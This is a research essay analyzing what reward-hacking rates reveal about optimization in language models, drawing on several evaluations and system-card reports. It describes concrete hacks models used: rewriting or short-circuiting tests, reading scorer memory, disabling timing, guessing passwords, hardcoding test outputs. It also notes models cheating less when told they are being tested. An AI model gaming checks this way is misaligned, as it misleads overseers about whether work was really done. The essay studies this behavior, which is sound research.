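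### Four routes to the same 2%

In the coding example, the model initially tampers in 0.01% of its answers, and those answers always pass. Several very different runs could produce a model that tampers 2% of the time.

One possibility is that a run with a KL penalty reaches its optimum exactly. With β = 0.095, the optimal policy tampers in 2% of answers, is honest in 89% and is careless in 9%. Its suboptimality gap is zero under the penalized objective and 0.42 under the coded reward.

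The model may also have rarely sampled the hack. Suppose each problem needs its own hack, which makes up one in 10,000 answers to that problem. With about 200 answers per problem, the model finds the hack on 2% of problems. If it learns every hack it finds, it will always tamper on those problems and never on the others. Even if it always writes honest solutions to the rest, an exploration gap leaves it 0.39 short of the maximum.

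A third explanation is that the run stopped before reaching the maximum. With natural policy gradient, exact gradients and no penalty, tampering reaches 2% after 10.5 time units and 4.5% after 12.5. Stopping early acts like a KL penalty in this setting, so the policy at 10.5 units is identical to the penalized optimum with β = 0.095. Testing the finished model therefore can't show whether early stopping or a penalty produced it.

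Finally, training may have punished tampering. If a monitor catches half of all attempts and cuts their reward from 1 to 0, tampering earns 0.5 on average, less than an honest solution's 0.6, so the best policy never tampers. A model that tampers 2% of the time and is otherwise honest falls only 0.002 short of the maximum, and the shortfall comes entirely from its tampering.

| Explanation for the 2% | Shortfall under the objective used in training | Evidence that would identify it |
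|---|---|---|
| Penalized optimum, fully reached | 0 | More training leaves the rate unchanged, but lowering β raises it |
| Hack rarely sampled | 0.39 | Rates on single problems are close to 0% or 100%, and demonstrations of the hack make it spread |
| Run stopped partway | 0.42 | The rate rises from checkpoint to checkpoint |
| Hacking punished | 0.002 | Training logs show that hacked answers earned less than honest ones |

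Most of this evidence requires checkpoints or training logs, which outside evaluators rarely have. They can still measure whether a model hacks occasionally on every problem or constantly on a few.

### One model, three rates

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 hacked much more often on some tasks than on others. It hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It hacked more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, it hacked in every run.

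The three rates come from the same weights, so the choice of tasks accounts for the differences. METR suggests that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because it could read the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have drawn attention to the possibility of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different.

These rates also count attempts that earned nothing. When METR read every run on three groups of RE-Bench tasks, it found many failed hacks that a search for suspiciously high scores had missed. On another task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers to programming problems, although nobody had supplied any. METR counted this as hacking because training may have instilled the habit. A policy that maximized the score on that task would not waste effort looking for answers that did not exist.

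Measured hacking rates are also uncertain because detection methods can miss hacks. METR compared two methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An automated monitor found four hacked runs and a search for high scores found three, with two runs in common. If the methods make independent errors, the estimated total is about six hacked runs (4 × 3 / 2), one more than the two methods found together. This estimate is rough because the counts are so small, and both methods could miss the same subtle hacks.

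### What counts as one run?

A reward-hacking rate also depends on the unit being counted. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) placed opportunities to hack in text-based games, where software can automatically detect when a model uses one. A model might find a file containing the solution, exploit a bug in the game's code, read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees. Each trajectory consists of three games and counts as hacked if the model hacks at least one of them.

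For example, GPT-5.4 exploited bugs in 7 of 25 trajectories (28%). That would be about 10% per game if hacks in different games were independent, but in longer trajectories of ten games, models often played several games before their first hack and then hacked in nearly every later game. An average rate can therefore combine trajectories in which the model never finds the hack with others in which it uses it almost constantly.

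The rates also varied by type of hack:

| Model | Hidden solution | Bug in the game | Reading the opponent's instructions | Altering the opponent's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |

A model's low rate on one hack does little to predict its rate on another. If a single underlying level of optimization determined how much a model hacked, the models would rank in roughly the same order in every column.

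When Roth and colleagues made three puzzles harder, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, hacking generally increased, as reward maximization would predict. If a hack always earns 1 and honest play succeeds with probability s, hacking has an advantage of 1 − s. The advantage is 0.05 when honest play succeeds 95% of the time and 0.8 when it succeeds 20% of the time. A low hacking rate on easy tasks may therefore mean only that hacking would have added little reward.

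### Does RL raise the rate?

Comparing models before and after RL gives more direct evidence about training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as searching logs and building data pipelines, all of which had honest solutions. Reward-hacking rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero shares its architecture and pretraining with DeepSeek-V3, which hacked in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL directly from the pretrained model, whereas V3's later training relied mainly on demonstrations. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero, do not overlap. Their widths imply roughly 275 scored cases per model, so V3's rate represents only one or two hacks. Thaman also reports V3 rates as low as 0.4% for single types of task. That would be less than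 one hack if each type covers only a fraction of these cases, so only the overall comparison is useful.

The difference probably reflects more than the strength of RL. R1-Zero also skipped the training on demonstrations that teaches a model to behave like an assistant. Anthropic used RL on the two Claude models that scored 0%, but combined it with other training, including safety training. Their rates may be low because training discouraged hacking, so they are poor evidence of weak optimization.

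Harder versions of the tasks allowed the same hacks, but an honest solution typically took 23 steps instead of 12. Claude Sonnet 4.5's hacking rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, o3's from 11.8% to 19.6% and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. Taken alone, Claude's increase could be due to chance, but none of the 13 models hacked less on the harder versions. Without changing the models, Thaman also blocked access to some files and strengthened the checks, which reduced the average hacking rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and left success on the tasks almost unchanged.

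*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after RL training for reasoning, in eight settings that included sales, customer service and programming. The rate of unintended but high-scoring behavior rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Coding problems were common in these models' RL training, so the models may have learned similar hacks during training.

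Some of the increase could be due to greater skill, since the models without RL sometimes did not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to have a chance to hack. OLMo 3 had the smallest increase, 32%, and its earlier version had already learned from the reasoning of RL-trained models. Its RL stage also included training on preferences, so RL on checked answers may not explain the whole increase. In vigji's experiment, the same family of models did not become more likely to side with graders, which suggests a model can exploit tasks more often without becoming more responsive to its grader.

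Giving a model more time to reason has a weaker effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found higher hacking rates with high reasoning effort than with low effort in all six models, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced hacking, and two Claude models hacked at least as often with reasoning off as at any other setting. Extra reasoning helps a model find a hack but also gives it a chance to reconsider.

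### Longer search on visible tests

Coding agents can also optimize a score without changing their weights, by repeatedly revising a program and keeping what passes. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agent sees tests of individual features, and hidden tests combine those features. In a database task, for example, visible tests check joining and grouping separately, and a hidden test uses both in one query. Zhao and colleagues measure hacking as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

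Nearly all the agents came close to the maximum visible score, but their hidden scores varied widely. The gap between the visible and hidden scores was about 43 to 48 percentage points for Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic. More search did not reliably shrink the gap, and in several settings it grew in the later steps. The gap tended to be larger for bigger programs. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

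Some of these failures were blatant hacks, such as when one agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized test inputs instead of compiling programs. But the gap also includes ordinary bugs. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Countdown-Code* that coding errors and poor generalization can make a program pass visible tests and fail hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps for less capable models, which may simply be worse at making features work together.

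The gap is an especially poor measure of optimizer strength here, because all the agents had almost maximized the visible score. They differed in which high-scoring program they found, and some of those programs were much better than others.

### Rates during training

Evaluations after training do not directly measure how far a model falls short of the maximum of its training objective. METR notes that models receive no reward for their scores on its tasks, so hacking there is evidence of what they learned during training. A developer has to examine the training episodes to find out how much reward a model got from hacking.

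Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, reports how often cheating earned reward during RL. Another Claude model reviewed episodes from every step of RL and flagged attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. In a large group of coding environments, successful cheating earned reward in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. These rates stayed roughly stable during training.

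Attempts were much more common. In environments shared with other recent models, the reviewer flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, with Mythos 5.1 at the low end. If the two groups of environments are similar, only about one in 330 of its attempts earned any reward.

The 0.06% rate is therefore mainly evidence that cheating rarely worked. An algorithm can reinforce a hack only when the hack earns reward, so even a very strong optimizer would produce few rewarded hacks in environments that block nearly all attempts. The frequent attempts could persist because policy gradient has almost no signal against trying if a failed attempt barely lowers the model's reward and the model then solves the task honestly.

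Hacking earned more reward in some of Anthropic's computer-use environments, where the model operates a simulated desktop. A few tasks opened on a login screen but gave the model no password, and it could earn reward by guessing one. Anthropic then tested Mythos 5.1 in environments whose training rewards didn't have this flaw. It tried to guess login details in every run, and in about 20% of runs it attempted more serious ways around the restriction. On other new tasks with different opportunities to hack, its hacking rate was about 15%.

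Anthropic's audit found that around half of its computer-use environments rewarded hacking or were vulnerable to it. Staff had checked these environments with older models, which were not capable enough to find some of the hacks. A more capable model can therefore discover rewards that its predecessors missed, even if the RL algorithm stays the same. Anthropic removed the affected environments from later runs and added training to discourage hacking. These changes could lower the next model's hacking rate even if the strength of optimization stayed the same.

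### When hacking starts

With small models, researchers can track how reward hacking emerges from the first update onward. Khalifa and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with a test. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to match an easier expression, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. Training rewards any answer that passes the test. A separate check, used only for measurement, records whether the answer solves the original puzzle.

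Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with GRPO on this reward. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, and the other six became better at solving the puzzles. They then gave the resistant models preliminary training on 15,599 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every answer that passed the test, and about 1.2% of them (fewer than 200) were hacks.

The models still hacked very rarely after this preliminary training, but most began to exploit the test within 100 steps of RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually hacked in 96% of its answers. Llama 3.1 8B almost never hacked, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

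Some of these models had low rates because the hack was rare in their training data. When Khalifa and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on a smaller set of 2,000 answers, with 5%, 10% or 20% hacks, its hacking rate rose to about 80% in every case. The 5% version contained only 100 hacks, fewer than the original set, so the share of hacks mattered more than their number. A larger share also made hacking start sooner.

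Even Llama 3.1 8B can learn to hack in other circumstances. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first trained it and three other open models on documents about flaws in a testing program, then ran 500 steps of GRPO on programming problems. All four learned to hack, although their instructions didn't mention hacking. The problems were so hard that honest solutions rarely passed, which gave hacking a larger advantage over solving the problems honestly than it had in Countdown.

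The models in this experiment also used different hacks to get the same reward. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B mostly ended the test program early with a success signal. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B instead added a configuration file that changed failed tests to passes. In Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to hack through RL alone and changed the target in all its hacks, whereas Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had seen o4-mini's hacks and almost always rewrote the test. The rate for one hack can therefore be zero because the model uses another.

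Changes to training had very different effects on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's reward. Every passing answer is either a real solution or a hack, so the coded reward is the sum of the two rates.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hacking rate | Real solutions | Implied coded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary answers include 1.2% hacks | 96% | at most 4% | at least 0.96 |
| Same, but all hacks removed first | near 0% | 78% | about 0.78 |
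| Hacks kept, mild instruction not to alter tests | below 20% | about 40% | below about 0.60 |
| Hacks kept, strict instruction not to alter tests | below 20% | 0% | below 0.20 |

Removing fewer than 200 hacks from the preliminary answers cut the final hacking rate from 96% to almost zero, with the same network, RL algorithm and reward. The model trained on the filtered answers solved far more puzzles but earned about 0.18 less reward than the hacking model. In this comparison, a low hacking rate accompanied a large suboptimality gap because the model rarely or never sampled the hack.

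The run with the strict instruction also had a low hacking rate, but this was because it solved no puzzles by the end, so it missed at least 0.80 of the available reward. Two runs with low hacking rates can therefore be very different distances from the maximum.

Khalifa and colleagues also tried reducing the reward for a hack from 1 to 1 − p. If a model has to choose between an honest attempt and a hack before it knows whether it can solve the puzzle, hacking has the higher expected reward whenever the model's chance of solving the puzzle honestly is below 1 − p. That threshold is 75% when p = 0.25 and 25% when p = 0.75. All the penalties kept hacking below 20%, and larger ones reduced it more, as they would for a perfect optimizer.

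Hacking learned on the puzzles also carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 4% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks before any of this training, and 41% were afterward. These percentages cannot be compared with rates that count every attempt. The model also switched from rewriting tests to copying expected outputs into the code.

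### The same weights in a different context

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, changed hacking rates without training any models. Each programming problem had a faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions prohibited writing code just to pass it. Honest agents could report the fault or submit correct code. 7% of agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when working alone.

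In other experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents who saw a cheat listed as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The instructions prohibited cheating in both cases, and each model's weights stayed fixed.

A visible cheat gives agents a working method and a sign that cheating is acceptable. Vaid partly separated these two effects. Showing single agents a working cheat without saying where it came from increased cheating from 4 of 60 agents to 12 of 60. Telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, without showing them a cheat, had a larger effect. Of these agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not told this. Many agents could therefore work out the cheat by themselves but normally did not use it.

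This distinction helps explain low hacking rates. A model that starts to hack only after seeing a working method may have been unable to find one, but a model that needs only a sentence saying a cheat would be accepted already had the ability, so something else kept its rate low. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time, so failure to find the cheat can't explain the result. Its true rate of cheating in such cases could still be as high as about 3.5%.

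The ranking of models also depends on the experiment. Hu and colleagues showed models ten passing programs from an agent that had learned to hack through RL. Claude Opus 4.7 then hacked in 85% of its own programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model was more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, while the one Claude model tested never cheated. The two studies used different versions of the models, so changes in training may explain some of the reversal.

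Some models also respond to signs that someone is testing them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a short, tentative experiment using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. On an ordinary benchmark task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 still exploited the flaw. A model may therefore cheat much less on an obvious test than in ordinary work.

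### What a rate can bound

A hacking rate becomes much more informative alongside the rate of honest success. Suppose that a hack is always available and always earns the maximum reward of 1, while failed answers earn 0. If a model hacks successfully in a share h of episodes and succeeds honestly in a share s, its distance from the maximum is:

shortfall = 1 − s − h

A model that hacks 2% of the time has a shortfall of zero if it solves everything else honestly, but 0.48 if it honestly solves only half of all tasks. The important number is the share of episodes in which the model failed although a working hack was available, which few evaluations report.

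Roth and colleagues come close to measuring how far an optimizer falls short of the maximum. In games with a hidden solution file, GPT-5.4 never opened the file and won 60% of the time. If winning were the whole objective, it would have missed 40% of the available reward. However, this is a shortfall on the evaluation's score, and training may have rewarded the model for leaving such files alone.

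The calculation is simpler for problems that are impossible to solve honestly, because s is zero. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists hacking rates of 37.5% and 20.0% on impossible coding problems under two conditions. A policy that maximized the test score would hack every time. These rates rule out such a policy on these problems, but they don't rule out one that nearly maximized a training objective that penalized hacking.

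A change in the rate also gives a lower limit on how far training moved the policy. If a behavior's frequency on a set of prompts rises from p to h, the KL divergence from the starting policy must be at least:

h · ln(h/p) + (1−h) · ln((1−h)/(1−p))

| Change in hacking rate | Minimum KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.01% to 2% (coding example) | 0.09 |
| 39% to 97% (the faulty checker in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*) | 0.8 |
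| 1.2% to 96% (Countdown, if the model began at the rate in its data) | 4.1 |

The last two runs both ended with nearly constant hacking, but the Countdown run needed at least five times the minimum movement for the faulty checker. A high hacking rate is therefore strong evidence of optimization only if hacking started out rare. A low final rate puts almost no lower limit on how far training moved the policy, and no upper limit either, since the policy may have moved a long way in other respects.

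The best argument for treating hacking as a sign of strong optimization is that RL can make it more common. In Countdown, a few hundred steps of ordinary GRPO turned a rare hack into the model's usual answer. RL also increased gaming in all four pairs tested by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. Some of o3's hacks took considerable skill. In one of METR's tasks, it searched the running program for the answer the scorer had already computed, returned it, and disabled part of the timing so its code appeared almost infinitely fast. Current methods can clearly reinforce complicated behavior that earns reward.

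The uneven rates suggest that the optimizer falls short of the maximum. A policy that took every available reward would not exploit a bug in one game and ignore the solution file in another, or hack in every run of one task and in fewer than 1% of runs elsewhere. This pattern fits a process that reinforces the particular hacks the model happens to sample and generalizes only partly to new ones. It is weaker evidence when training penalized hacking, because penalties can also make the rates uneven by suppressing only some hacks.

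The two readings are compatible if they concern different parts of the gap. The rapid spread of a hack shows that the learning gap can become small once the hack appears in the samples. Unused opportunities to hack are better evidence of an exploration gap, especially where a few demonstrations are enough to start the hacking, as with most of the resistant models in Countdown.
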